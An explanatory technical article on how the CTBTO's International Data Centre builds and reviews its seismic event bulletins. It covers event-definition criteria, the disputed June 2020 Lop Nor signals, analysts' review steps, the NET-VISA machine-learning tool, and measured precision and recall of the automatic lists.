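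The first condition does not mention primary stations, so auxiliary stations presumably count. An event recorded by two arrays and one auxiliary station would then enter the LEB, though its sum is still 3.6. The three three-component stations with a sum of 4.2 would also qualify, as would three stations that supplied only arrival times, although their sum of 3.0 is too low even for the automatic lists. But two arrays alone, which are enough for SEL3, are not enough for the LEB unless the event is of particular interest. The LEB's criteria are therefore looser than the REB's, but they are not simply halfway between those of SEL3 and the REB.

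From 2000 to 2020, the LEB contained 818,394 events and the REB contained 666,465. About 152,000 events, or some 20 a day, were only in the LEB.

Graham and Le Bras don't explain why the analysts keep these events, but there are practical reasons to. Once an analyst has decided that three weak arrivals came from a small earthquake, the decision should be recorded so that nobody builds a different event from the same arrivals. An event just below the minimum may also matter later if a government asks about the area. The condition about particular interest also lets analysts use their judgement, because an event recorded by two stations near a known test site may deserve more attention than one recorded by five in an earthquake zone, and fixed weights can't account for that.

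### A separate minimum for one station

Coyne and colleagues mention a third minimum, 2.6, for events located from one station. For these events, the times count as before, but each direction or slowness counts 0.5 at an array and 0.25 at a three-component station, for both first and later waves.

With these weights, a P wave alone gives 2.0 at an array and 1.5 at a three-component station. Adding an S wave raises these totals to 3.7 and 2.7. Reaching the minimum of 2.6 therefore takes at least two waves from the same source.

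Coyne and colleagues write that a single-station event with a weight of 2.6 is saved "in the automatic bulletin". It is unclear how this fits with the 3.55 minimum, and they don't say which bulletin they mean. The bulletin can't ordinarily be one of the three Standard Event Lists, because under the network weights the same two waves give only 3.3 at an array and 2.1 at a three-component station. Most likely, the 2.6 rule belongs to station processing, and these events go into an internal list of rough locations that network processing can use.

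### The signals of 22 June 2020

A dispute in 2026 concerned an event too weak to be listed in the REB. On 6 February, at the Conference on Disarmament, the American Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, describes the accusation as much more detailed than earlier American statements. The CTBTO responded that it had seen no seismic evidence of a test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of an explosion near the test site in public seismic data, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

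On 17 February another American official, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw, said that station PS23 in Kazakhstan had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nor, 720 km away (Landay, 2026, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything else and ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast. China denies the accusation.

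The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, confirmed the same day that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 UTC (CTBTO, 2026). The approximate coordinates he gave for them are about 60 km from each other. Floyd said the network can currently identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These two were far below that level, and this data alone was not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

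The statement does not give the number of stations. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said that the signal was weak and that only one station had recorded it. One P wave and one S wave there would add up to 3.3 if the station is an array, which is too little even for the automatic lists. Identifying more waves in the recording would raise the sum, but the REB requires three stations. The event could enter the LEB only if an analyst had judged it to be of particular interest, and there was probably little reason to do so in June 2020.

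Kitov checked the REB for the surrounding region and found one event that day, at 10:38 UTC, about 400 km north-west of the coordinates Floyd gave. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and 19 associated P waves. The network was therefore working in that part of China an hour and twenty minutes after the disputed signals. Magnitude is logarithmic, with each unit representing a tenfold increase in amplitude. A shock of 2.75 produces waves with about one-thirteenth the amplitude of those from a shock of 3.87, so it is unsurprising that only the larger event met the rule.

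Kitov estimates that the REB for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, so a government can be fairly confident that no event of magnitude 4 or more occurred at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020. That excludes a test like those documented there between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). The REB provides almost no evidence either way about an event of magnitude 2.75, because an event that small would probably be missing from it whether it was an earthquake, a mining blast or a bomb.

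This also explains how the CTBTO could report no evidence of a nuclear test and then, days later, report that it had detected two events with weak signals of unknown cause. The event definition criteria limit only what goes into the lists, so signatories could still analyse the recordings from PS23, as the United States evidently did.

The recordings give some support to the American claim. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* quotes a press release in which NORSAR describes compressional (P) waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, a pattern that can point to an explosion. But NORSAR adds that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, particularly when the data come from a single station. An earthquake sends out stronger P waves in some directions than in others, and a single station records only the waves that left in its direction.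 NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a test. The public seismic evidence supports this position better than it supports the American claim. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, which may justify more confidence, but outsiders can't check it.

Accounts also differ on how many events there were. Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion" and Floyd of two events. Floyd's coordinates are 60 km apart, but locations from one array are too imprecise for that distance to show whether there was one event or two.

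Kitov compared signals from 21 to 23 June with recordings of 76 earlier events in the region. He found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining and other industrial work. No analyst has reviewed the 30 events, and he does not identify any of them as the source of the signals at 09:18.

A large explosion can also produce a small magnitude. Yeaw alleged that China had used **decoupling**, setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock. Kitov writes that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a one-kiloton explosion from seismic monitoring, although in hard rock the gas may escape through cracks and reveal the explosion. Floyd's figure of 500 tonnes presumably assumes no such cavity, in which case it can't rule out a larger, decoupled explosion.

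The United States is still working on how to detect such tests. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* that the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 in an experiment focused on decoupled explosions.

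## Reviewing the last automatic list by hand

Analysts begin with SEL3 and go through each day of data in five steps. Qorbani and colleagues, who belong to the team that does the work, give this order:

| Step | What the analyst examines | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | Every SEL3 entry | Arrivals, location, and whether the event stays at all |
| Scanner | Extra events that two programs propose | New events join the list |
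| Manual scanning | Recordings and arrivals that belong to no event | New events join the list |
| Review | Every event saved so far | Location, arrivals and measurements |
| Quality check | The day's list as a whole | Faulty or inconsistent entries |

Events that the analysts save go into the LEB, and also into the REB if they qualify.

### The first pass

The analyst opens each SEL3 entry and looks at the recordings behind it. Network processing used only the measurements, so this is the first check since station processing of whether there is a wave at the marked time. The screen shows the traces from different stations, marked with the arrivals the software found and the times when other waves from the same source should appear.

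The IDC is rebuilding the system that analysts use for this. *IDC System Specification Document* (Harris and Lober, 2014) requires the new version to let an analyst open any stored recording and request more data from auxiliary stations during the review. New data must appear on the screen within a minute of reaching the IDC. CTBTO reports that in 2025 it continued to test a new analysis interface from the American national data centre, and that 25 national data centres tried an early version and sent comments.

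The analyst can change almost everything in an entry. They can move an onset, rename an arrival, remeasure its direction and slowness over a better stretch of the recording, add or remove arrivals, and recalculate the location. The analyst keeps an entry if one source, at one place and time, accounts for the recordings, including those from sensitive nearby stations that show no signal.

### Six repairs in one example

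Suppose an earthquake strikes 40 km below the sea floor off northern Japan at 12:00:00. SEL3 has an entry for it, based on P waves at an array in Norway, an array in Kazakhstan and a three-component station in Canada. The weights add to 5.0. SEL3 also has an entry at nearly the same place ten seconds later and one in the South Atlantic, each based on two arrays.

The analyst starts with the Norwegian recording. With a different filter, the trace begins to move 1.2 seconds before the software's mark, so the analyst corrects the onset. For a P wave from that far away, 1.2 seconds corresponds to at least 13 km along the ground.

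The Canadian arrival came at the expected time but from the wrong direction. The ground motion indicates a source to the south, whereas Japan lies to the north-west. Direction estimates from a single site are imprecise, but an error of well over 90 degrees is hard to believe. The analyst finds two leftover arrivals at other stations that fit a small shock in the Caribbean and reassigns the Canadian arrival to that shock. The original entry was a mixed event, which the analyst has now split into two.

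This leaves the Japanese earthquake with two arrays and a weight of 3.6, too little for the REB. But an array in central Australia should have recorded it about ten minutes after the origin time. The software detected nothing there because the signal rose to only 3.2 times the background, below the threshold of 3.5. The analyst sees a small pulse within a second of the predicted time and adds it. The event now has three stations and a weight of 5.4, so it qualifies again.

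An analyst can reasonably accept a weaker signal than the detector can. The detector tests every moment of the day, and over that time noise will produce many pulses as large as the weak signal. Noise will seldom produce one within a second of when the signal from a known event should arrive.

The analyst next reviews the entry ten seconds later. Its arrivals in Norway and Kazakhstan each follow the first P wave by about ten seconds. They could come from a second shock at the same place, or they could be pP waves from the first earthquake that bounced off the surface above it. The delay of a pP wave grows slightly with distance, while two shocks at one place would be the same interval apart at every station. For an earthquake this shallow, the difference is only about a second, so the analyst also has to judge the shape of the pulses. If they look like pP, the analyst merges the split event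 by renaming the arrivals, attaching them to the first earthquake and removing the surplus entry.

The South Atlantic entry is the last to review. The arrival times at its two arrays are consistent, but a much closer and quieter station recorded nothing. The analyst deletes the event, so its two arrivals can be used in other events.

The changes in this example depend on one another. If the analyst had not found the Australian arrival, removing the Canadian one would have kept the earthquake out of the REB. An analyst therefore has to recalculate the entry and look at it again after each change.

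### Why pP matters

P waves at distant stations determine latitude and longitude fairly well but give little information about depth, because they leave the source steeply downwards. If the calculation places the source 16 km deeper, the waves travel up to 16 km less and, at 8 km/s, arrive about two seconds earlier at every distant station. Making the origin time two seconds later cancels this almost exactly, so least-squares solutions ranging from shallow and early to deep and late fit the arrivals about equally well.

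A pP wave removes most of this freedom, because a deeper source shortens the path of P and lengthens the path of pP. For a wave that leaves almost vertically:

delay of pP after P ≈ 2 × depth / wave speed

At a depth of 40 km and a speed of 8 km/s, the delay is ten seconds. A timing error of half a second changes the depth by only 2 km. Once analysts know the depth, they can calculate the origin time. They may also be able to map the event's position more accurately, especially if most of the stations lie on one side of it.

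Graham and Le Bras count the defining arrivals per event for each type of wave, using only the events that contain that type. They find that only P supplies more than pP. They attribute pP's importance in the bulletin to the analysts, who use it to constrain depth.

Depth is also one of the screening tests, so if an analyst mistakes a later pulse from a shallow explosion for pP, the resulting false depth might exclude the event from the screened bulletin.

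### How many arrivals the analysts change

Graham and Le Bras give four figures for the arrivals in REB events from 2000 to 2020:

- 73% were already in the same event in SEL3.
- 47% have a new time.
- 32% have a new name.
- 23% are arrivals that the analysts added.

The figures add up to 175% because one arrival can belong to several groups. The Norwegian P wave in the example was already in the right event and also received a new time. Since 73% and 47% add up to 120%, analysts must have changed the times of at least 20% of the arrivals even though they were already in the right event. At most 53% kept both their event and their time.

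Arrivals from the same SEL3 event and added arrivals together make up 96%. The other 4% may be arrivals that analysts moved from one event to another, like the Canadian one, but Graham and Le Bras do not define their groups precisely enough to tell.

These figures measure how often analysts intervene, not how often the software was badly wrong, since a shift of a tenth of a second counts as a new time just as a shift of five seconds does. The 23% is probably the most informative figure, because an added arrival is evidence the automatic event lacked, and it can be what gets the event into the REB.

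### The scanner and NET-VISA

After the first pass, two programs propose events that SEL3 lacks. The older one, Global Association's scanner, uses theoretical travel times to build possible events from seismic arrivals, making use of stations that are especially sensitive to small shocks in certain areas. The other is NET-VISA. The analyst examines each proposal like a SEL3 entry and can repair, save or reject it.

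NET-VISA grew out of an effort, begun in 2009, to bring machine-learning researchers into test-ban monitoring. Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth published the method in 2013. It searches for the most probable set of events, using a model of how events, stations and noise produce detections.

In the model, every detection has one of three origins. It is a wave from an event, part of the **coda** (the trail of scattered waves that follows an earlier arrival), or a false detection. For each possible event, the program compares the probability that the event happened with the probability that it did not and that its arrivals are only noise or coda. In simplified form:

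odds = prior × [p × fit / noise, for each station that detected it] × [1 − p, for each station that did not]

The terms in brackets are multiplied together over the stations. The prior is the probability of an event at that place before the program uses any detections. For each station, p is the probability that the station detects an event of that size at that place. The fit is the probability of the measured time, direction, slowness and amplitude if the event is real, and the noise term is the probability of a similar detection without the event.

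Global Association largely lacks the last bracket. When a station records nothing, the odds that the event is real fall by a twentieth if the station had a 5% chance of detecting it, and by a factor of 50 if it had a 98% chance. NORSAR estimated a 98% chance for the station at Torodi in the case of the false event in north-west Africa, so the missing detection there would alone have counted heavily against the event.

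NET-VISA is also less sensitive to poor measurements than least squares is. It models timing errors with a Laplace distribution, so the penalty grows in proportion to the error. In least squares, doubling the error quadruples the penalty, so one bad arrival can shift a location a long way.

NET-VISA starts from the detections instead of a grid. It treats each detection as a possible P wave and works back to a source. It then alternates between reassigning arrivals and trying small random changes to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude. Finally, it discards events that explain the detections no better than noise does.

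The prior comes largely from a map of past earthquakes, so NET-VISA might discount an explosion in a place with no past earthquakes. To guard against this, the designers gave every place on Earth some probability. They also checked North Korea's test of February 2013. The event scored 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale, and its unusual location had lowered its score by only 12.7 points.

This is reassuring about an explosion of that size, which the IDC measured at magnitude 4.9, but less so about a weak one. In the 2013 data, location penalties ranged from 4.4 to 23.8 points, and a difference that large could determine whether an event with only three or four arrivals is kept. Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, planned to test such cases with artificial data, including an explosion near a large aftershock sequence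 and one in the area where the network is least sensitive.

### How well NET-VISA works

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports 60% fewer missed events than with Global Association, and much more accurate locations. Le Bras and colleagues checked this independently by searching three lists for 292 events from 2013 that the International Seismological Centre had located to within 5 km. NET-VISA's list came from a later run on the 2013 data. The last column covers the 93 events that appear in all three lists.

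| List | Confirmed events it contains | Average location error |
|---|---|---|
| SEL3 | 99 | 75 km |
| NET-VISA | 135 | 90 km |
| LEB | 126 | 19 km |

The same 144 events were absent from every list, most of them presumably because they were too small. If these count as missed, NET-VISA missed only 19% fewer events than SEL3 (157 against 193). If only the 148 events in at least one list count, NET-VISA missed 73% fewer (13 against 49). The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on which events one thinks the software could have found.

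NET-VISA located the events in common slightly less accurately than SEL3, which contradicts the claim that it is more accurate. This result is for one version of the program in one year, and later versions may do better. But both programs were at least 75 km out on average, compared with 19 km for the analysts, so analysts still have to locate events even if NET-VISA helps find them.

The LEB, the analysts' list, also lacked 22 confirmed events that the software found. In 2013 the analysts did not yet have NET-VISA's proposals to work from, so this result was a fair argument for giving them the program.

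### NET-VISA in daily use

The IDC introduced the program gradually. In July 2017 the program began to produce its own list alongside SEL3. Analysts looked at this new list but did not use it for the REB. From January 2018 all analysts used it as a source of extra events, at first with data from primary seismic stations only. In June 2018 the IDC added the other wave data.

In an earlier trial using five days of data, the IDC removed from the LEB the events that analysts had found by scanning, then showed two analysts what NET-VISA proposed in addition to SEL3. They accepted 75 of the 177 proposals, and 33 of those 75 met the REB's rule. More than half of the proposals were therefore wrong or too doubtful to keep, which is tolerable when someone checks each one.

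Graham and Le Bras report that after 1 January 2018, added events made up a larger share of the LEB than of the REB. They suggest that the REB may have become more complete once analysts used NET-VISA, and want a longer record to confirm it. A simpler explanation may be that many of the added events are real but too weakly recorded to be included in the REB.

Figures from the eastern Mediterranean fit this. Between July 2018 and September 2019, NET-VISA listed 3,188 events there and SEL3 listed 1,478. NET-VISA used arrivals from one auxiliary station on Crete 5,050 times, while SEL3 used them 331 times. Analysts confirmed at least some of these events, but an event that depends on an auxiliary station can enter the LEB and still not qualify for the REB.

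Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) later tested NET-VISA in a full sequence of automatic runs and had an analyst judge the output, as they report in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. The 2025 decision to make NET-VISA's list the starting point for review would move the program from the scanner step to the first pass.

### Manual scanning

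Both programs miss some real events. The analyst looks for these among the arrivals not yet assigned to an event and in the recordings. A strong pulse at an array is a good starting point because its direction and slowness give a rough location for the source. The analyst calculates when waves from there should have reached other stations and checks their recordings around those times for pulses the detector missed. If enough pulses fit a common source, the analyst adds a new event.

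In earlier years, analysts followed up a strong leftover arrival only if they happened to notice one while working on something else. Graham and Le Bras (2021) do not list manual scanning as a step, but Qorbani and colleagues (2023) do. Scanning may have become routine in between, or the later list may be more detailed.

The data have no natural point at which an analyst should stop searching. Graham and Le Bras calculate that the number of events rises by a factor of 10^1.33, or about 21, for each drop of one magnitude. Searching half a magnitude lower would therefore mean handling four to five times as many events. In practice the LEB's conditions set the limit, since most pulses that appear at only one or two stations can't become entries however long an analyst studies them.

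Infrasound still had no scanning tool in 2021, when Graham and Le Bras listed one as a possible project. CTBTO says the infrasound software it released in 2025 has a new, easier interface for analysts.

### Review and quality check

In the review step, an analyst rechecks the location, choice of arrivals and measurements for the events in the LEB. Qorbani and colleagues distinguish between associate and lead analysts, so a lead analyst probably checks an associate's work, although this is not specified in the published descriptions. The reviewer can still change an event, and may notice a missing arrival or a doubtful pP more easily than the analyst who has just built it.

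The quality check covers the whole day's list, so it can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single event. Two entries a few seconds apart may be one earthquake, or two events may include waves that came from a third. Graham and Le Bras say that magnitudes, source mechanisms and water reflections should be consistent.

This needs a separate check because an analyst can mistake a water reflection for pP. Under the sea, some of the upward-going wave passes through the sea floor and reflects off the surface of the water. If the water is 4 km deep and sound travels through it at 1.5 km/s, the reflection arrives 5.3 seconds after pP. Mistaking it for pP would make the event about 21 km too deep, putting the earthquake off Japan at 61 km instead of 40 km. That depth is plausible for the region, so the error might be noticeable only when the event is compared with its neighbours.

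### Inheriting the software's mistakes

An analyst who starts from an automatic list may accept too many of its events. The analyst uses the automatic location to decide where to look for more arrivals, and may mistake noise for them. Suppose that noise at each station produces a pulse of acceptable size once a minute, and that the analyst accepts any pulse within two seconds of the predicted time. Each station then has about a 7% chance of producing a false match for an event that never happened, and an analyst who checks 20 stations can expect to find at least one. Checking direction and slowness will rule out many of these coincidences at arrays, but fewer at single sites.

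The figures for changed arrivals and rejected events show that analysts do not approve the entries without checking them. But these figures count only corrections, so they don't measure how many errors every reviewer missed.

Missed events, by contrast, leave nothing in the list to make an analyst suspicious. Scanning addresses this by starting from the arrivals that the list failed to explain, but it does not find everything. Before NET-VISA came into use, two analysts used its proposals to re-examine three days for which the LEB was already complete. They accepted 42 further events out of 116, and six of the 42 met the REB's rule. The software, the older scanner and the analysts had therefore missed about two events a day that belonged in the REB.

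The review step is a weaker check than it sounds, because the reviewer sees the event as the first analyst left it, with arrivals already named and a location already calculated. This works well for catching slips, but less well for catching a wrong idea that made sense to the first analyst, since the same arrangement of the evidence may persuade the reviewer too. A stricter check, which is not among the five steps, would have a second analyst build events from the recordings without seeing either list, but this would duplicate much of the work.

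Analysts' mistakes can also affect the automatic list. Le Bras and colleagues explain that NET-VISA learns its probabilities from the reviewed bulletins. If analysts habitually overlook weak waves at a certain station, the program will learn that the station rarely detects such events and will propose fewer of them. At first the IDC recalculated most of the seismic statistics every week, from the latest 60 days of the LEB. The approved version uses a much longer period, and Shashkin and colleagues describe keeping the resulting statistics in use for a year or longer. With the longer period, one month of mistakes will do little damage, but a long-standing habit will have more influence and take longer to disappear.

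Changing the starting list also makes manual scanning more important. Until now, NET-VISA has been used to check a list made by a different program. Once its own list is the starting point, running it again in the scanner step will add little, because it will tend to miss the same events. Unless the IDC keeps using Global Association's scanner, analysts will have to do most of the independent searching. NET-VISA's better initial list may well be worth this greater reliance on analysts.

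## Measuring what the review changes

From 2000 to 2020, about half of the entries in SEL3 never reached the REB, and analysts added about one in six of the events in the REB, according to Graham and Le Bras. For the LEB, which has looser conditions, analysts rejected about 43% of the SEL3 entries and added about 20% of the events. A government that acts on SEL3 gets its information days earlier, but about half of the entries will not appear in the REB, and some real events are missing.

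### Precision and recall

Two standard measures describe this trade-off. **Precision** is the share of a list's entries that are right, and **recall** is the share of the events that belong in the list that it actually contains. With the REB as the standard:

precision = SEL3 entries kept for the REB / all SEL3 entries

recall = SEL3 entries kept for the REB / all REB events

| Standard | Precision of SEL3 | Recall of SEL3 |
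|---|---|---|
| REB | 50% | 83% |
| LEB | 57% | 80% |

For every 100 SEL3 entries, analysts keep 50 for the REB and add about 10 events that the software missed. The software found 50 of these roughly 60 REB events, or about 83%.

The published totals fit these rates. Qorbani and colleagues count 1,270,000 SEL3 events, 945,000 LEB events and 760,000 REB events between June 1999 and May 2023. If half of the SEL3 events (635,000) make up 83% of the REB, the REB should hold about 765,000 events, which is within 1% of the real total even though the two periods differ slightly. The same calculation for the LEB gives about 905,000, which is 4% too low. Rounding and the LEB's rapid growth after 2020 may each explain part of that gap.

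The 760,000 events include some 130,000 that analysts added, so the share of SEL3 entries that survive is lower than the 60% obtained by dividing 760,000 by 1,270,000.

The yearly totals vary widely, with peaks in 2004–2005 and 2011, when the great earthquakes off Sumatra and Japan set off long series of aftershocks. The long-term trend is upwards. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* (Ali and Alamneh) gives totals of 815,005 REB events and 1,019,870 LEB events from January 2000 to the end of 2024. Subtracting the totals for 2000 to 2020 gives the pace for 2021 to 2024.

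| | 2000–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| REB events per day | 87 | 102 |
| LEB events per day | 107 | 138 |
| LEB events that did not qualify for the REB | 19% | 26% |

The LEB has grown faster than the REB, so analysts now spend a larger share of their work on events recorded too weakly for the REB. New stations and NET-VISA's proposals have probably both contributed.

SEL3's recall against the LEB appears to have fallen since the early years. *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis* (Kebede and Koch, 2007) reports that analysts added 13% of LEB events in 2005. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the figure was about 20% by 2023. Recall may have fallen without the software getting worse, because it counts only the events that somebody found. When analysts search harder, recall falls even if SEL3 stays the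 same. Ali and Alamneh find that the great majority of the added events are below magnitude 4.0 and that most have fewer than eight defining arrivals.

### What happens to a rejected entry

Of the entries in SEL3, 50% do not reach the REB and 43% do not reach the LEB. The difference, 7% of all SEL3 entries, is events that the analysts accepted but that did not meet the REB's rule. These make up about one in seven of the entries missing from the REB. NORSAR describes such events as real, so an entry's absence from the REB does not always mean that it was false.

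Some of the other rejected entries also came from real earthquakes. Kebede and Koch explain that analysts discard entries that the software built from invalid detections or from waves belonging to other events. When the software splits one event into two entries and an analyst merges them, one entry counts as rejected, although all its waves came from a real earthquake. The published figures do not separate these cases from entries that consist only of noise, so at most 43% of SEL3 entries were noise alone.

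A kept entry, in turn, is not always a correct one. The IDC gives every event an identification number, which stays the same when an analyst changes the location. Kebede and Koch matched SEL3 with the LEB by this number for the whole of 2005:

- SEL3 had 46,483 events and the LEB had 30,019.
- 25,991 events were in both lists, which gives SEL3 a precision of 55.9% and a recall of 86.6%.
- 62.9% of the shared events moved by less than one degree (about 111 km) during the review.
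- About 11% moved by five degrees or more, and a few moved by over 100 degrees, more than a quarter of the way around the Earth.

If an entry's location moves 100 degrees in review, little of the original entry remains except its number. When an entry counts as correct only if it survived review and was within one degree of the analysts' location, the precision of SEL3 in 2005 was 35%. That test is demanding for small events recorded by few stations, but it is closer to what a government needs if it wants to know which country an event was in.

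The matching rule can also be very loose. When the IDC checks its automatic bulletins, it counts two events as the same if they share at least one arrival, according to *Recovery of low-magnitude seismic events before the July 29, 2025, Kamchatka megathrust* (2026). Any figure for precision or recall should therefore be reported with the matching rule used.

### The first list

SEL1 appears to have a higher rejection rate than SEL3. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 587,407 SEL1 events from October 2013 to November 2023. Two of its authors work at Israel's national data centre. The paper counted an event as valid if the LEB had exactly one event within five degrees and 60 seconds of it that shared arrivals from at least two stations. By this definition, 41.6%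 were valid, so analysts had in effect rejected 58%.

This is 15 percentage points higher than the 43% for SEL3, but the difference may not all be due to the later processing runs. The 43% almost certainly comes from matching by identification number, which counts events as shared even if they moved a long way. In 2005, 11% of the shared events moved by five degrees or more. Counting them as rejected would have raised that year's rate from 44% to about 50%, so the matching rule may explain about six of the 15 points. The other nine could come from the different years, the way Cohen and colleagues filtered their data, or a real difference between the lists.

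Nobody appears to have published a comparison of SEL1, SEL2 and SEL3 for the same days under the same rule, so the improvement in the automatic lists from each hour of waiting can't be calculated from public figures. Anyone with access to all three lists could calculate it easily.

Cohen and colleagues wanted to find out whether software could reject the false entries earlier. Like NET-VISA, their method counts missing detections as evidence. For each event they calculate a score with three parts:

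fit = Σ log p (stations that detected it) + Σ log (1 − p) (stations that did not) + Σ log f (measured times and amplitudes)

Here p is again a station's probability of detecting the event, and f is the probability density of the station's measurement. They estimated both from earlier events in the LEB. They then divided each part by the number of stations involved and passed the results to a simple classifier, along with the event's depth, magnitude and number of stations. They left out location, because a State that knew where the software tended to dismiss events could exploit this.

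The classifiers were trained on data up to the end of October 2022 and tested on the 61,658 events of the following year. The last column shows how many invalid events each classifier removes when set to keep 95% of the valid ones.

| Classifier | Information used | Invalid events removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Depth, magnitude, station counts | 30% |
| Logistic regression | The same, plus times and amplitudes | 35% |
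| Logistic regression | The same, plus detections and non-detections | 59% |
| Random forest | Which stations were working and which detected the event | 64% |
| Random forest | All of the above | 72% |

The large gain comes from the pattern of which stations recorded the event and which did not. Arrival times hardly help. The false events fitted the predicted times slightly better than the real ones did, probably because the software had selected arrivals that agreed in time and had only a few to fit.

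If the share of valid events in the test year was also 41.6%, the best classifier would raise the precision of SEL1 to about 70%. It would also delete nearly 1,300 valid events a year, or three to four a day. That is too many when the goal is to detect even a single small explosion, unless the software only marks doubtful events and analysts decide whether to delete them. Cohen and colleagues present the method as a screening tool that would reduce the analysts' workload.

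### Checking the REB against a second bulletin

All the figures so far treat the analysts' list as the truth. One way to test this assumption is to have other people produce a bulletin for the same period. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, by Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, compares the REB for 15 to 17 September 2024 with an independent baseline bulletin that the CTBTO prepared several weeks later.

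| | Target | Magnitude 4.0 and above | Magnitude 3.5 and above | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the baseline | | 63 | 169 | 238 |
| Events in the REB | | 62 | 172 | 251 |
| Baseline events also in the REB | at least 98% | 61 (97%) | 156 (92%) | 215 (90%) |
| REB events not in the baseline | at most 4% | 1 (2%) | 16 (9%) | 36 (14%) |
| Shared events with overlapping error ellipses | at least 96% | 59 (97%) | 144 (92%) | 193 (90%) |

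(The poster prints 16.7% for the 36 extra events, but this divides them by the 215 shared events instead of the 251 in the REB.)

At magnitude 4.0 and above, the REB met two of the three targets and missed the other by one event. Across all magnitudes, it missed all three. Saragiotis and colleagues argue that comparing bulletins at low magnitudes is not meaningful because small events are so numerous. This is reasonable for setting targets, but a magnitude of 4.0 corresponds to an unconcealed explosion of 250 to 400 tonnes in hard rock, so the disagreements begin in a range that matters for the treaty.

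An earlier comparison gave nearly the same result. In 2000 the prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, was still running alongside the new IDC in Vienna, with nominally the same software and data. Israelsson's *Comparison of PIDC and IDC Event Bulletins* compared their reviewed bulletins for 35 days. About 80% of the events were in both, and each centre had about 10% that the other lacked. The same calculation for 2024 gives 78%, since 215 of the 274 different events in the two bulletins were in both.

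Half of the events that only one centre listed in 2000 had appeared in some form in the other centre's SEL3. Quite a few had enough automatic detections at both centres to qualify, but one team accepted them and the other rejected them. Analysts in Arlington read arrival times from filtered recordings, while those in Vienna used unfiltered ones where possible, which may be why the Arlington times were on average 0.3 seconds later. The centres also sometimes had different data and software settings, so the analysts did not cause all of the disagreement.

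Measured against the 2024 baseline, the REB had a recall of 90% and a precision of 86%. SEL3 has a recall of 83% against the REB, so the software finds almost as many of the listed events as a second review might. Its precision, at 50%, is much further below the REB's. The review therefore does more to remove false entries than to find missing events. This comparison is rough because it covers three days and uses a different matching rule.

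### Looking for events that everyone missed

Two teams of analysts may overlook the same events, especially if they use similar tools. A stricter test needs another way of finding them. In *International Data Centre: Reviewed Event Bulletin vs. Waveform Cross-Correlation Bulletin* (2012), Bobrov and seven colleagues at the CTBTO searched with recordings of known earthquakes as templates, the method on which Kitov also works. At each step along the new data they calculated a correlation coefficient:

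CC = Σ xy / √(Σ x² × Σ y²)

Here x is the template and y is the new recording. The result is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The size of the signal does not affect the result, so a template from a magnitude 4.7 earthquake can also detect a magnitude 3.7 earthquake from the same place.

The team chose a very hard case, the aftershocks of the surface-wave magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Sumatra on 11 April 2012. They used 16 early aftershocks as templates to search 44 days of recordings from seven arrays.

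| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Aftershocks in the REB | 1,181 |
| Signals that matched a template | 621,111 |
| Possible events, counted separately for each template | 34,957 |
| Possible events after removing duplicates | 4,924 |
| Possible events with no counterpart in the REB | 2,763 |

The IDC's analysts did not have time to examine all 2,763 candidates, so they reviewed samples under the normal rules. In a random sample of 250, they confirmed 70 new events that met the REB's criteria and rejected 88 candidates. The other 92 belonged to known aftershocks or the waves trailing them. The analysts also reviewed all 109 candidates from one template and found 38 new events, then found another 11 among the 40 candidates recorded by six or seven arrays.

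Scaling up the random sample gives about 750 missing events, and scaling up the single template gives about 600. The team divides these estimates by the 1,181 aftershocks in the REB and writes that the REB missed 50% to 65% of events. As a share of all qualifying aftershocks, including those it missed, the REB missed about 34% to 39%. Kitov, a member of the team, probably means the same kind of ratio when he puts the events missing from the REB at 50% to 70%.

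Magnitudes between 3.6 and 3.8 were the most common among the new events, just below the level of about 3.9 at which Graham and Le Bras consider the worldwide REB complete. But some were larger. In the first day, the search found five aftershocks that all seven arrays had recorded but that were missing from SEL3. The largest had a magnitude of 4.95 and came 13 minutes after the main shock. The team calls this gap unacceptable for monitoring and points out that a State could use one like it to hide a test. The State would need to have its device ready and wait for a great earthquake, but in the hours after one, the absence of an event from SEL3 does not prove that none occurred, even at magnitude 4.9.

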